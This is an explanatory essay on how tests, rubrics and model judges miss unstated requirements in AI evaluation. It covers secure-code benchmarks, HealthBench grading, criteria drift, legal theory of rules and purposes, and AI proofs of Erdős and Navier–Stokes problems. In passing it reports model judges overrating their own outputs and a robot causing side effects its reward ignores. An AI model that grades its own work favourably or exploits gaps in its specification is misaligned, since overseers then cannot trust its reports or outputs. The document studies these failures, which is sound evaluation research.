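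Wu, Ge and colleagues built LSCBench, the newest of these benchmarks, from 150 vulnerabilities in real software. They removed the code that contained each vulnerability and had an agent rewrite it from a description of what it did, which had to fit both the vulnerable and the repaired version. For each vulnerability, the agent had three separate tasks, which were to fill in a function, write a whole file and rebuild a larger part of the project. To make sure that the security tests examined behaviour, the researchers ran them on vulnerable code with the repair pasted in as comments and required that code to fail.

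Claude Fable 5 did best, writing code that both worked and was secure on 25.1% of the 450 tasks. Wu, Ge and colleagues also tested four other models with an extra sentence in the instructions, asking for code that was "secure and free of any plausible vulnerabilities".

| Model | Works | Works and is secure | Works, with reminder | Works and is secure, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 87.6% | 46.2% |
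| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 91.8% | 37.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 87.6% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 70.4% | 19.1% |

Without the reminder, 72% of the GPT-5.6 Sol programs that passed the functional tests failed the security tests. This figure isn't an estimate for ordinary code, because every task involves code where a human developer had already made a mistake, and most tasks come from vulnerabilities chosen partly because their repairs were large. The gap was much smaller in *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026), where Claude Sonnet 5.5 attempted 48 other tasks. It wrote working code in 94.2% of attempts and working, secure code in 86.7%. Repetition didn't help with the rest, since the model wrote insecure code in all five attempts at six of the 48 tasks.

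The reminder in LSCBench also helps to separate two causes of failure. It raised the share of working, secure programs by 15 to 21 points for three of the four models, so part of the original shortfall arose because nobody had asked for security. The reminder made security a stated requirement, but GPT-5.6 Sol still wrote working but insecure programs for 41% of the tasks. Someone who ran only the functional tests would still accept those programs, so their failure is now an evaluation gap rather than a requirement gap.

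The reminder helped least where the security requirement depended on a decision specific to the application. Even without it, the six models avoided memory errors, such as reading past the end of a stored list, in about a third of attempts. A careful programmer can prevent these errors without knowing who will use the program. But on tasks about exposing private information, only one of 144 attempts passed both sets of tests, and the reminder hardly improved this. Wu, Ge and colleagues explain that a model can't tell from the code or a general request for security which data the owner wants to keep private. That group has only eight vulnerabilities, so the exact rate is uncertain, but the explanation is plausible.

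Asking for security can also make programs less likely to work. In the experiment with Claude Sonnet 5.5, a security-focused prompt raised the share of secure programs from 87.1% to 91.2%, but the share that worked fell from 94.2% to 88.8%. The share that were both secure and working rose by only about one percentage point.

### Benchmarks of mergeable code

Lu and colleagues cite METR's findings as a reason for building FrontierCode, which grades whether a maintainer would merge an agent's patch. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each. The agent receives a short request and the project's general guidelines but doesn't see the developers' detailed criteria.

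Some of those criteria are ordinary tests. Others limit which files the patch may change, or require the agent's own tests to fail on the original code, as they should if they detect the problem. A language model judges qualities such as readability. A patch scores zero if it misses any "blocking" criterion, meaning one the maintainer would reject it for missing. Otherwise its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets. The average score is therefore never higher than the share of patches that meet every blocking criterion, and is usually lower.

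The second version, from October 2026, has larger tasks and 43% more blocking criteria. Cognition reports the following scores for some of the models:

| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

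At least 45.5% of the patches from Claude Opus 5.5 therefore had no blocking fault. The models' scores are also much further apart on the new version. Cognition particularly emphasises "thoroughness", which means meeting requirements that an agent should infer from the request and the existing code. For instance, if a user reports a bug in one part of a program and a neighbouring part has the same bug, a thorough agent fixes both. But the new tasks are larger and more varied, so unstated needs may explain only some of the difference.

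These scores are based on a demanding standard, and Cognition has a commercial interest in the subject. While preparing the tasks, its reviewers often found subtle problems, including one security flaw, in human-written changes that the projects had merged. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution now differs from the merged change. A patch could therefore score badly on FrontierCode even though the project would have accepted it.

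### Blame and soundness

One objection is that an unstated need is the requester's fault. On this view, an agent that does everything it was asked to do has done its job, and a customer who wants secure code can ask for it. The LSCBench results partly support this, since a one-sentence reminder nearly doubled GPT-5.6 Sol's share of working, secure programs. OpenAI took a similar view in its audit of SWE-Bench Pro, where it counted hidden tests for unmentioned details as faults in the benchmark.

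Cognition deliberately grades agents on things the request doesn't mention. It contrasts this with Terminal-Bench 4.0, where one task's instructions specify that the program must treat the number 1 and the value "True" as equal. Such a task measures how well an agent follows instructions, but not whether it notices what they leave out.

The two approaches are compatible if the hidden requirements are ones that a competent developer could infer. It is fair to expect an agent to guess that an uploaded file shouldn't control the server, but not that an error message must read "invalid value" instead of "number must be positive". Many cases fall in between. A developer might guess that a customer's home address should be kept private but have no way of knowing whether the name of the customer's employer should be too.

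Fairness matters when people compare agents or decide who should be liable for a mistake, but it doesn't determine whether an output is sound. Suppose a program stores customers' dates of birth, and only the company's lawyers know of a rule that forbids this. The agent that wrote the program did nothing wrong, but the company still can't use the program. If the instructions had included the rule and the agent had ignored it, the agent would be at fault, but the company would have the same reason not to install the program.

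Knowing who is to blame also helps in deciding what to fix. Developers can try to improve an agent that misses something it could have inferred, but if only the requester knew about a need, the requester has to state it, perhaps after the agent asks. The LSCBench agents couldn't ask, because Wu, Ge and colleagues had switched off their interactive tools, and METR's agents couldn't respond to reviews. Someone working with an agent can usually answer its questions and give it feedback, so part of the measured gap might disappear in ordinary use. But somebody has to notice that there is something to ask about, and a user who imports an ordinary archive with the Kimi K3 program would see nothing wrong.

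The objection is right that if any unstated wish counted as part of the purpose, a requester could reject good work by inventing a new wish afterwards. People may also disagree about who should decide what the purpose was. But many of the needs in these studies don't depend only on what the requester wants. When a vulnerable program exposes people's private data, those people suffer the same harm whether the requester or the agent was at fault, and they had no part in writing the specification.

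## Rubrics and model judges for outputs that cannot be run

Nobody can run an essay, a legal memo or a piece of medical advice, so somebody has to read it and judge it. To make such judgements more consistent, experts write a rubric for the task, with a number of points for each criterion. A person or a model judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and the score is the sum of the points earned, usually divided by the most an answer could earn. (This is an *analytic* rubric. A *holistic* one asks the judge for a single overall grade.)

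In a rubric, the criteria are the stated requirements, and marking the output against them is the check. A judge who marks a criterion wrongly creates an evaluation gap, while an expert who leaves out a criterion creates a requirement gap. Researchers have measured marking errors much more often than missing criteria.

### HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) applies this method to medical answers at scale. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A group of 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. A language model generated most of the conversations. The model under test writes a reply, and GPT-4.1 marks it against each criterion. According to TechRound, a criterion is worth up to 10 points or carries a penalty, and each conversation gets a score between 0 and 1. HealthBench has no minimum standard,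 so an answer can fail any criterion and make up the points on others. *GAPS* (2025), which introduces a rival benchmark, also objects that the physicians weighted the criteria without a transparent rationale.

OpenAI compared the grader with physicians on 34 criteria that recur across conversations. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, reanalysed the data, which contain 60,896 marks by 186 physicians. The measure of agreement is macro F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing met and unmet criteria. Because the physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, a grader that always answered "met" would be right 77% of the time but have a macro F1 of only about 0.44. The grader, GPT-4.1, scored 0.709. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports 0.698 for a newer open model on the same data and 0.672 for the physicians, each compared with the others.

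The grader therefore marks about as well as a physician, though that is not a very high standard, because physicians who marked the same answer on the same criterion disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Differences between individual physicians explain only 2.4% of the variation in marks, so few of them were consistently strict or lenient. They disagreed more often when the conversation lacked information that a doctor would want, but not when the medical evidence was uncertain.

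These physicians were all applying existing criteria, so their agreement is little evidence that the criteria were complete. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) comes closer to testing completeness, because several clinicians each wrote their own rubric for the same case. The rubrics' rankings of the same ten AI-written notes had median correlations of 0.38 to 0.57, so two clinicians' rubrics put a given pair of notes in the same order roughly 70 to 80% of the time.

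### Newer medical benchmarks

OpenAI published a successor in April 2026. According to OpenMFM's review, *HealthBench Professional* (2026), the successor uses real tasks from clinicians, and at least three physicians examined every example.

ClinConsensus, a benchmark from Zheng and colleagues, has 2,500 Chinese cases with exactly 30 yes-or-no criteria each. An answer that meets fewer than 10 gets no credit. Zheng and colleagues chose 10 because physicians who answered 285 of the cases themselves met 10.19 criteria on average, or 34%. Eleven language models met between 39.6% and 52.1%. The two results aren't strictly comparable, since physicians graded the physicians' answers and GPT-5.1 graded the models'. But if practising doctors meet only a third of the criteria, the rubric probably measures an answer's coverage at least as much as clinical skill.

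The newest comparable benchmark, *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (November 2026), tested its automated grader against three chief physicians who had not helped to write the rubrics, using 159 items covering 53 diseases or conditions. The grader counted as acceptable if its macro F1 was at least the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if its margin of error included their average. Like the test of HealthBench's grader, this one measures how well a grader applies criteria that are already written.

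### A dangerous dose in a 90% answer

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot what to do about a two-year-old's fever, and physicians have written this rubric:

| Criterion | Points | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Lists the warning signs that need urgent care | 15 | Yes |
| Explains when to call a doctor | 10 | Yes |
| Explains how to keep the child drinking | 10 | Yes |
| Asks about other symptoms and medicines | 10 | Yes |
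| Avoids unexplained medical terms | 5 | No |

The answer earns 45 of 50 points but recommends paracetamol at ten times the right dose. No criterion mentions doses, so correcting the dose or leaving it out wouldn't change the score, even with a more accurate judge.

Once somebody has thought of doses, there are several ways to add them:

| Change to the rubric | Score |
|---|---|
| Award 5 points for a safe dose | 45 of 55 (82%) |
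| Deduct 10 points for an unsafe dose | 35 of 50 (70%) |
| Give zero for an unsafe dose (a veto) | 0 |

Only the veto keeps good advice about drinks from offsetting the unsafe dose. But if the answer had recommended aspirin instead, which can cause a rare and serious illness in young children, a veto on unsafe doses would leave the score at 90%. A broader veto on "any dangerous advice" covers both cases, but the judge then has to recognize the danger without help from the rubric. Zheng and colleagues accept a similar limit for ClinConsensus, whose criteria all count equally and so don't reflect how serious an error is. They don't offer the score as a substitute for a full safety audit.

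Vetoes suit some purposes. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a reviewer of AI-written clinical notes agreed that a monitor should flag any note that lacks even one critical fact, but also wanted to know how many were missing. But vetoes also cause more false rejections. If a rubric has ten vetoes and the judge wrongly triggers each one 3% of the time, independently, it will reject 26% of sound answers.

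A model judge may also fail to enforce a veto. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that required a screenplay about a real NFL quarterback. The judge found that both answers failed the quarterback requirement, then chose one because it met four of the five criteria. It is safer to have the judge mark the criteria and let ordinary code apply the veto. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models overrate their own outputs on HealthBench, and that negative criteria (penalties) make this worse.

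An overall judgement could in principle catch the dose, the aspirin and anything else, but model judges often miss problems they weren't asked to look for. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) reports an experiment in which judges gave an overall verdict on reports, some of which had missed a finding. Claude Sonnet passed all the incomplete reports, and Claude Opus passed 75% of them. The paper explains, "Nothing asked the judge to check completeness." With six hand-written checks, the judge caught every flaw and still passed 95.8% of the correct reports.

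An overall verdict also requires a judge to weigh criteria against each other. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two replies to someone asking how to get to campus. One offers two options and mentions the cost, and the other briefly recommends a single option. If the rubric rewards all these qualities but gives no weights, it doesn't determine a winner. In 400 conflicts of this general kind, GPT-6.1-sol chose a winner without stating the necessary trade-off 29.8% of the time. Fixed points like HealthBench's avoid this problem because the physicians have already made the trade-off, though not necessarily well.

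### Criteria that people find by grading

Physicians who had read a few answers with dangerous doses would probably have put doses in the rubric. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed this kind of learning in nine people who build products with language models. The participants used EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria, asks the user to grade some outputs as good or bad, and selects the automatic checks that best match those grades. The outputs were mostly lists of names that a model had found in tweets.

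Participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they worked out those criteria by grading, which Shankar and colleagues call *criteria drift*. Some participants added criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and others reinterpreted existing ones. Two participants first rejected any list that contained something other than a proper noun, but later wanted to require only that *most* items be proper nouns. Another had to decide whether it mattered that the model only sometimes kept the hashtag in "#Nike", and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

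Adding a criterion usually brings the stated requirements closer to the purpose. Relaxing one is harder to interpret, because the first version may have been too strict, or the participant may have got used to what the model could do. Shankar and colleagues conclude that people cannot completely determine the criteria before judging outputs. Their study had nine people work on one supplied task for about an hour, which is too little evidence for such a general claim, but the finding fits the clinical and software cases, in which experts recognized needs they had not written down.

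Later work supports only part of this account. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The two ratings agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.59. The average rose by just 0.44 points on a ten-point scale, which could be chance, and the researchers gave the individual criteria about the same relative importance both times. These results look more like inconsistency than a steady change of standards. But the study used a fixed list of criteria, so it couldn't show whether people would have discovered new ones.

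*RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) automates the discovery of criteria for spreadsheets. In its example, a user asks for a column of totals. One attempt uses formulas, and another pastes in the same numbers as fixed values, which won't update when the data change. A rubric that checks only the numbers gives both full marks, but comparing the two attempts makes the missing criterion obvious. The system's rubrics passed 29.5% of wrong outputs, compared with 42.6% for rubrics that the same model wrote from the task and the original spreadsheet. Besides reading attempts, the system had the advantage of seeing how the reference solution changed the spreadsheet. When it repaired rubrics using a single attempt, grading didn't improve.

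### Rubric scores and experts' overall preferences

If experts recognize quality more easily than they can describe it, their overall preferences might be more accurate than their rubric scores. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *JudgmentBench* with 51 lawyers and 30 legal tasks. They instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to produce work at three levels of quality. For each task, a lawyer either scored the outputs with an expert-written rubric or compared them in pairs.

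| | Rubric | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Better output came out ahead | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Average correlation with the intended ranking | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Median time per judgement | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

The correlations differ so much because each combines many lawyers' judgements. Pooling enough judgements that are right two times in three produces nearly the right ranking, but pooling judgements that are only slightly better than chance often doesn't.

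The advantage may partly be a preference for longer answers. Yang and colleagues produced new pairs that reversed whether the better output was the longer one, and estimated that length accounts for about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over chance. Without that share, the lawyers' preferences would have been right about 56% of the time, close to the rubric's 54%. But thorough legal work tends to be longer, so some of the effect of length may reflect quality. The rubrics may also have been poor. In about three-quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria, the better and worse outputs earned the same points. GPT-5.4 also did better with preferences than with these rubrics, partly because the rubrics' penalties cancelled out some of the points that better outputs earned.

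Other studies favour rubrics. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues tested seven model judges on 1,147 pairs of answers with known human preferences. Accuracy was 39 to 57% without a rubric and 73 to 85% with one written by a person. They had chosen difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer or better formatted, so the benefit would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs. *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026) found a smaller benefit for feedback on essays. GPT-5.5 matched the experts' consensus on 125 of 136 pairs with a rubric and on 107 without one. The two pieces of feedback in each pair were similar in length, so length can't explain the difference.

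Rubrics seem to help when they direct a judge to what separates good answers from bad ones, and splitting quality into separate criteria doesn't guarantee that. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) reports one task on which a model's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.536 with a single overall rubric and 0.167 with separate criteria. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), essays by language models earned higher total scores than those by Korean students, mainly for organization and formal features. The students had the highest or joint highest averages for creativity and natural phrasing, although the three readers agreed poorly on those criteria.

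Rubrics can also make judges more consistent without making them more accurate. For example, three judges that use the fever rubric will all give the tenfold dose 45 points. In *Prosa* (2026), three model judges ranked 16 models identically when they used filtered rubrics. When they gave overall scores instead, the two judges that differed most agreed on only 7 of the 16 places. But *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying a rubric could make model judges agree more with each other without detectably increasing their agreement with experts.

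### When the rubric and the judge miss the same thing

A model judge normally receives criteria and instructions to mark them. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) write in *The Coverage Selection Gap* that "an evaluator cannot apply a criterion absent from its rubric". But judges sometimes depart from their instructions. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) describes one that rewarded an answer for being in the same language as the user's request, which the rubric didn't ask for. A judge might therefore flag the dangerous dose even if the rubric doesn't mention it, but nobody can rely on this, and the judges in that paper also overlooked requirements that were in the rubric.

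The risk is greater when a language model also writes the rubric, because the judge may be unable to notice what the rubric leaves out. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues found that model-written rubrics contained only 26 to 54% of the criteria in human-written rubrics for the same tasks. In one task, a user asked for a program that would convert every SQL database query into a query for MongoDB, a different kind of database. The human rubric required the answer to acknowledge that this was unrealistic. The model's rubric instead required particular programming tools, so the judge rejected an honest answer with a limited scope and accepted a partial converter presented as complete.

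Models can often think of the missing criteria but fail to select them. Karkehabadi and colleagues had a model propose a large pool of criteria for four legal due-diligence tasks, and the pool covered 88% of the criteria in the experts' rubrics. They ranked the pool automatically and kept the top 60 for each task, which covered only 35%, although 60 well-chosen criteria could have covered the full 88%. The ranking favoured criteria that resembled many others in the pool, so an unusual but important requirement could easily rank near the bottom. The exact percentages are uncertain because the same model wrote the criteria and judged whether they matched the experts', and no human checked the matches.

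Using different models helps only if they make different mistakes. Hasanbeig and colleagues repaired some of their rubrics by comparing attempts by three models from two companies. AI agents audited 19 of the repairs and judged that 11 improved the rubric and 4 made it worse. Some of the repaired rubrics accepted a mistake that all three models had made, because comparing the attempts did not reveal it.

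## Whether there is a purpose beyond the stated criteria

People who complain that a test suite, a formal specification or a rubric has left something out assume that it has a purpose beyond its written criteria, which people can use to correct those criteria. Some people reject this assumption and hold that an output that passes has done everything anyone can ask of it. Lawyers, philosophers and economists have long had a similar argument about rules and contracts, and mathematicians had one in 2026 about proofs by AI systems.

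### The argument that passing is enough

Suppose a company orders a program and publishes the tests it has to pass. A supplier delivers a program that passes them, and the company refuses to pay because the program isn't what it really wanted. The supplier could argue as follows:

1. People should judge an output only by standards that its maker could have known in advance.
2. The stated requirements are the only such standards.
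3. A purpose beyond them gives people nothing definite to judge by. Anyone who tries to say what the purpose is produces another statement, which somebody else can call incomplete, and so on without end.

Therefore nobody has grounds to call an output unsound if it meets the stated requirements.

The argument has a good deal in its favour. With published tests, suppliers know what the work will involve and are all held to the same standard, and a third party can settle a dispute by running the tests again. An appeal to an unstated purpose has none of these advantages, and a dishonest customer could use one to reject any program. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argues in *Playing by the Rules* (1991) that a rule isn't functioning as a rule if people set it aside whenever following it wouldn't serve its purpose. People who want the benefits of a rule have to accept some bad results,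 which can be worthwhile if they don't trust whoever would otherwise interpret the purpose.

International trade relies on a check of this kind. Under a letter of credit, a bank promises to pay a seller who presents certain documents, such as a shipping company's receipt for the goods. The bank checks the documents against a list and never inspects the goods, because it isn't in a position to judge them. In *Sztejn v. J. Henry Schroder Banking Corporation* (1941), a buyer who had ordered bristles alleged that the seller had shipped cow hair and rubbish with documents describing them as bristles. The New York court assumed for the time being that the allegation was true and allowed the buyer's suit to stop the payment to proceed. Even this very literal system therefore has an exception for fraud, but the exception is narrow, and a seller who ships poor bristles in good faith still gets paid.

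As with blame for insecure code, fairness can decide who gets paid but not whether the output is sound, because cow hair with the right documents is still not bristles. And when someone has an AI system write a program for their own use, there may be no supplier to treat unfairly.

### Standards that nobody had to state

The claim that only stated requirements can be known in advance is also doubtful, because makers usually know a good deal that nobody has told them. Aristotle explains in the *Nicomachean Ethics* (book V, chapter 10) why written laws depend on such knowledge. A law has to be general, but situations vary too much for any general wording to be right every time. When a law gives the wrong result in an unusual case, Aristotle says a judge should correct it by asking what the lawgiver would have said if present, and he calls this correction *equity*. In an example from the *Rhetoric*,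 a law punishes wounding with iron, and a man who hits someone while wearing an iron ring is guilty by its wording, although he hasn't done what the law was meant to prevent.

Judges applying equity have to ask what the lawgiver would have said rather than substitute their own preferences, and they can get the answer wrong.

The best-known modern debate on this is an exchange between H. L. A. Hart and Lon Fuller in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1958. Hart imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. It clearly covers cars, but may or may not cover bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. Hart called the clear cases the core of a word's meaning and the uncertain ones its penumbra. He argued that judges have to look beyond the rule's words to decide cases in the penumbra, but that a rule can guide people only if it has a core. Fuller replied that even the core depends on the rule's purpose.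 He gave the example of residents who want to put a working truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but the rule was presumably not meant to keep out monuments.

Another of Fuller's examples contains both kinds of error a check can make. A rule forbids sleeping in a railway station. A passenger waiting for a delayed train nods off sitting upright, while a man with a blanket and pillow has settled down for the night but isn't asleep yet. Under the rule's wording, only the passenger has broken it. Counting the passenger as a violator is a false rejection, and letting the man with the pillow stay is a false acceptance.

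Hart could answer that the authorities can add exceptions for monuments and tired passengers, and that until they do, a police officer who enforces what a rule is "really" for is using a power that nobody granted. This is a serious objection to letting every officer interpret purposes. But somebody has to notice when an exception is missing, and the only way to do that is to compare the rule with its purpose. Fuller also did not think that purposes made publicity unnecessary, and *The Morality of Law* (1964) requires rules to be public, clear and not retroactive.

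Economists have studied the same difficulty in contracts. Nearly every contract is *incomplete*, meaning that it doesn't specify what should happen in every situation. The parties can't foresee everything, writing out every contingency would cost too much, and some facts are impossible to prove in court. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, compares the reward that designers give an AI system to an incomplete contract. In one example, a robot rewarded for carrying boxes across a room knocks over a vase in its path because the reward doesn't mention vases. A human worker would walk around the vase. The worker's contract doesn't mention vases either, but it includes *implied terms* that come from law and custom and that the worker already knows. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on AI systems that can fill gaps in the same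 way, since designers can't expect to write a reward that has no gaps.

Implied terms also partly answer the worry that a purpose could justify rejecting anything. Courts look for terms that both parties would have taken for granted, not terms that one party would now like, and they usually respect a contract that expressly says otherwise. However, this depends on shared customs, which exist for vases but may not exist for a new kind of work, such as a proof too long for anyone to read.

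### Whether the demand for completeness ever ends

The regress in the supplier's third premise is harder to answer. Suppose the people who ordered a key-value store add the sentence "the store must keep whatever its clients save". Somebody can ask whether that includes keeping it through a fire, and the answer will be another sentence that may leave something out. Krentsel and colleagues accept this much when they say that a purpose has no official written form. So comparing a list of requirements with another text cannot show that the list is complete.

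People can still find mistakes in the list. A shop owner whose database has lost an address knows that something is wrong without a complete theory of what databases are for. A doctor can recognize a tenfold dose as dangerous without being able to list every dangerous piece of advice. Because of the regress, nobody can guarantee that no further needs will come to light, but people can correct the requirements one mistake at a time.

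The regress also affects stated requirements. Ludwig Wittgenstein pointed out in the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that if people could follow a rule only by interpreting it, they would have to interpret each interpretation too. He concluded that there must be a way of grasping a rule that isn't an interpretation, and that people show it when they follow the rule in practice. If the regress proved that no purpose lies beyond the written requirements, it would also prove that the requirements have no definite meaning. A proof checker applies its rules mechanically, but people still have to decide whether the formal statement means what they intended.

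A customer who claims to have wanted a feature all along may be making that up, but other people can look for evidence. The customer may have asked for the feature in an earlier letter, which would support the claim, or happily accepted a similar program without it, which would weaken the claim. If nobody mentioned the feature, nobody in the same trade would expect it, and earlier work also lacked it, the customer probably invented the purpose afterwards.

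### Purposes that take shape later

Aristotle's test assumes that there is something the lawgiver would have said. Hart gives a reason to doubt this in *The Concept of Law* (1961). A town that bans vehicles from its park has decided that quiet matters more than the convenience of drivers. It may never have thought about electric toy cars, and so may not have decided whether to give up some quiet for the pleasure of children who drive them. On Hart's account, the town's aim is indeterminate on this point and becomes more definite when the town decides, so there is no earlier answer to discover.

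This suggests a view between the supplier's and Aristotle's. There is a purpose beyond the stated criteria, but people form part of it by looking at outputs that meet those criteria, as the participants did when their criteria drifted while they graded a model's lists of names. On this view, some disputes about a passing output don't already have a correct answer, so the people involved have to decide. It is fairer to apply their decision to later outputs than to blame the maker of the first one.

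The view also makes it easy for people who already have an output to fool themselves into thinking that it is what they wanted, or that they never wanted it. So evidence of what they wanted deserves extra weight if it predates the output. Mathematics often has a lot of such evidence, because people publish their questions long before anyone answers them.

### The intended Erdős problems

In December 2025, Google DeepMind gave 700 problems to Aletheia, an AI agent for mathematical research. All were marked as open on Thomas Bloom's website of Erdős problems. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, report the results. Aletheia includes a component that checks proofs written in ordinary language, and it left 212 answers as possibly correct. Mathematicians then graded these. They found 12 ambiguous, for instance because the question was open-ended,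 and marked the other 200 as follows:

| Verdict | Answers | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but not for the question Erdős intended | 50 | 25% |
| Correct for the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

A perfect check on the mathematics would have removed the 137 flawed answers and left 63, of which only about one in five answered the intended question. Feng and colleagues spent the most time on the last step, checking whether each answer was already in the literature and whether it addressed the right problem. Before this step, substantially more answers had seemed to address the right problem. Eight of the final 13 turned out to have solutions in earlier publications.

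Most of the 50 misdirected answers aren't strong evidence for a purpose beyond the written words, because they came from missing definitions. Nobody had given Aletheia the definitions on Bloom's website, so it often used a different standard meaning for a technical term. For example, a *convolution* of two sequences combines pairs of terms whose positions either add up or multiply to a given number, depending on the convention, and the website states which convention applies. A defender of stated criteria can therefore accept most of these failures and ask only that whoever does the work be given the criteria. That reply doesn't cover the problems that were stated wrongly on the website or by Erdős himself.

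Problem 75, one of those, is about graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. A graph's *chromatic number* is the smallest number of colours needed to colour all the points so that no line joins two points of the same colour. Erdős asked whether there is a graph with chromatic number ℵ₁, the smallest uncountable infinity, in which every large enough finite part contains a large group of points with no lines between them. Aletheia answered yes with a correct proof that used a theorem from 2020.

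The website had copied the question accurately from a 1995 paper by Erdős, but after consulting outside experts, Feng and colleagues concluded that Erdős had misstated it there. Their correction to a stronger version of the question requires the graph to have only ℵ₁ points. Without that limit, a solver can use a far larger graph, as another DeepMind model did when it answered the stronger version.

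Erdős had stated the problem correctly in two other papers, one from 1982 and one also from 1995. The people who rejected Aletheia's answer weren't inventing a purpose to suit themselves, because the evidence for it had been in print for decades. Someone who believes only in stated criteria could reply that they merely replaced one statement with another. But they needed a reason to trust two of the papers over the third, and that reason can't be found in the papers alone. An expert who understands why Erdős was asking can provide it, using the kind of judgement that Aristotle wanted from a judge.

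Sometimes even an expert can't tell which question was intended. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, mention Problem 741, part of which depends on the "density" of a set of whole numbers, roughly the share of all whole numbers that belong to the set. If that share keeps rising and falling as one counts higher, mathematicians use an upper density and a lower density instead. An AI system disproved the claim for exact density and proved it for upper density, but the lower density version remains open. The website now marks the problem as solved. Erdős may have had one of the three in mind, but the wording would be just as natural if he had never needed to choose among them.

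When Adamczewski and Bloom found several possible questions in one problem, they chose the one that best captured its "spirit", usually the hardest, and fixed that question before any AI system attempted it. This answers much of the supplier's complaint, because they used the purpose to write the criterion, and nobody can appeal to that purpose later to reject a proof that the criterion accepts.

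### A fluid with an outside force

OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations raised a different difficulty, because here the Lean statement wasn't a misformalization and the official problem said what its author intended to write. The equations describe the velocity u and pressure p of a fluid that can't be compressed. The main one is

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u − ν∆u + ∇p = f,

where ν is the fluid's viscosity, or internal friction, and f is an outside force, such as gravity or the push of a propeller. The question is whether a smooth flow can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call *blowup*.

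Charles Fefferman of Princeton wrote the official statement of the Navier–Stokes problem for the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution. The statement lists four alternatives, any one of which is enough to prove. Under A and B, the flow always stays smooth if there is no outside force. Under C and D, the flow can break down, and the solver may choose a smooth outside force. A and C are about unlimited space, while B and D are about a pattern that repeats in every direction. OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* proves C and D. In its proof, the fluid starts at rest and forms a vortex that shrinks towards a single point while its speed grows without limit.

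Being free to choose the force makes the problem easier, but not trivial, because the force must be smooth. As OpenAI explains, one can take any incompressible flow, calculate the left side of the equation and call the result f, and the equation then holds automatically. It is hard to find a flow that blows up while f stays smooth, because separate terms on the left become infinite and have to cancel very precisely.

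Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* reported that most experts write the problem without the force because they assume it doesn't affect whether a fluid blows up. The article said the problem was solved as written, but not as many experts imagine it. About two weeks later, Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* described the proof as apparently eligible for the prize, but only through a "controversial loophole".

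"I was thrilled that the problem was solved," Fefferman said in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Aristotle's judge has to work out what an absent lawgiver would have said, but Fefferman, the lawgiver in this case, was available and called the problem solved. The remarks in the article don't discuss the force directly, but Fefferman did explain why a fluid without walls is of special interest. If there are walls, the blowup may come from the way the fluid meets them, but without walls "it's the fluid doing the crazy stuff". Someone who cares most about the unforced case could similarly argue that a blowup with a force may come from the force, but the official statement leaves out walls and explicitly allows forces.

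For people who want to know about the unforced case, alternative C is like a partial post-condition. A proof of unforced blowup from suitable starting conditions would satisfy it, since a force of zero is smooth, but so would proofs that leave their question open. Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster answered that question in November with a heavily AI-assisted proof, which they also formalized in Lean. Tao (2026) outlines it in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. The proof starts with an approximate solution, found numerically, that repeats its shape at ever smaller scales, and then shows that an exact solution exists nearby.

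A fluid can blow up with or without an outside force, as the experts had assumed. But OpenAI's proof hadn't established the unforced case, so anyone who took "solved" to include it would have been mistaken until that case was settled about ten weeks later.

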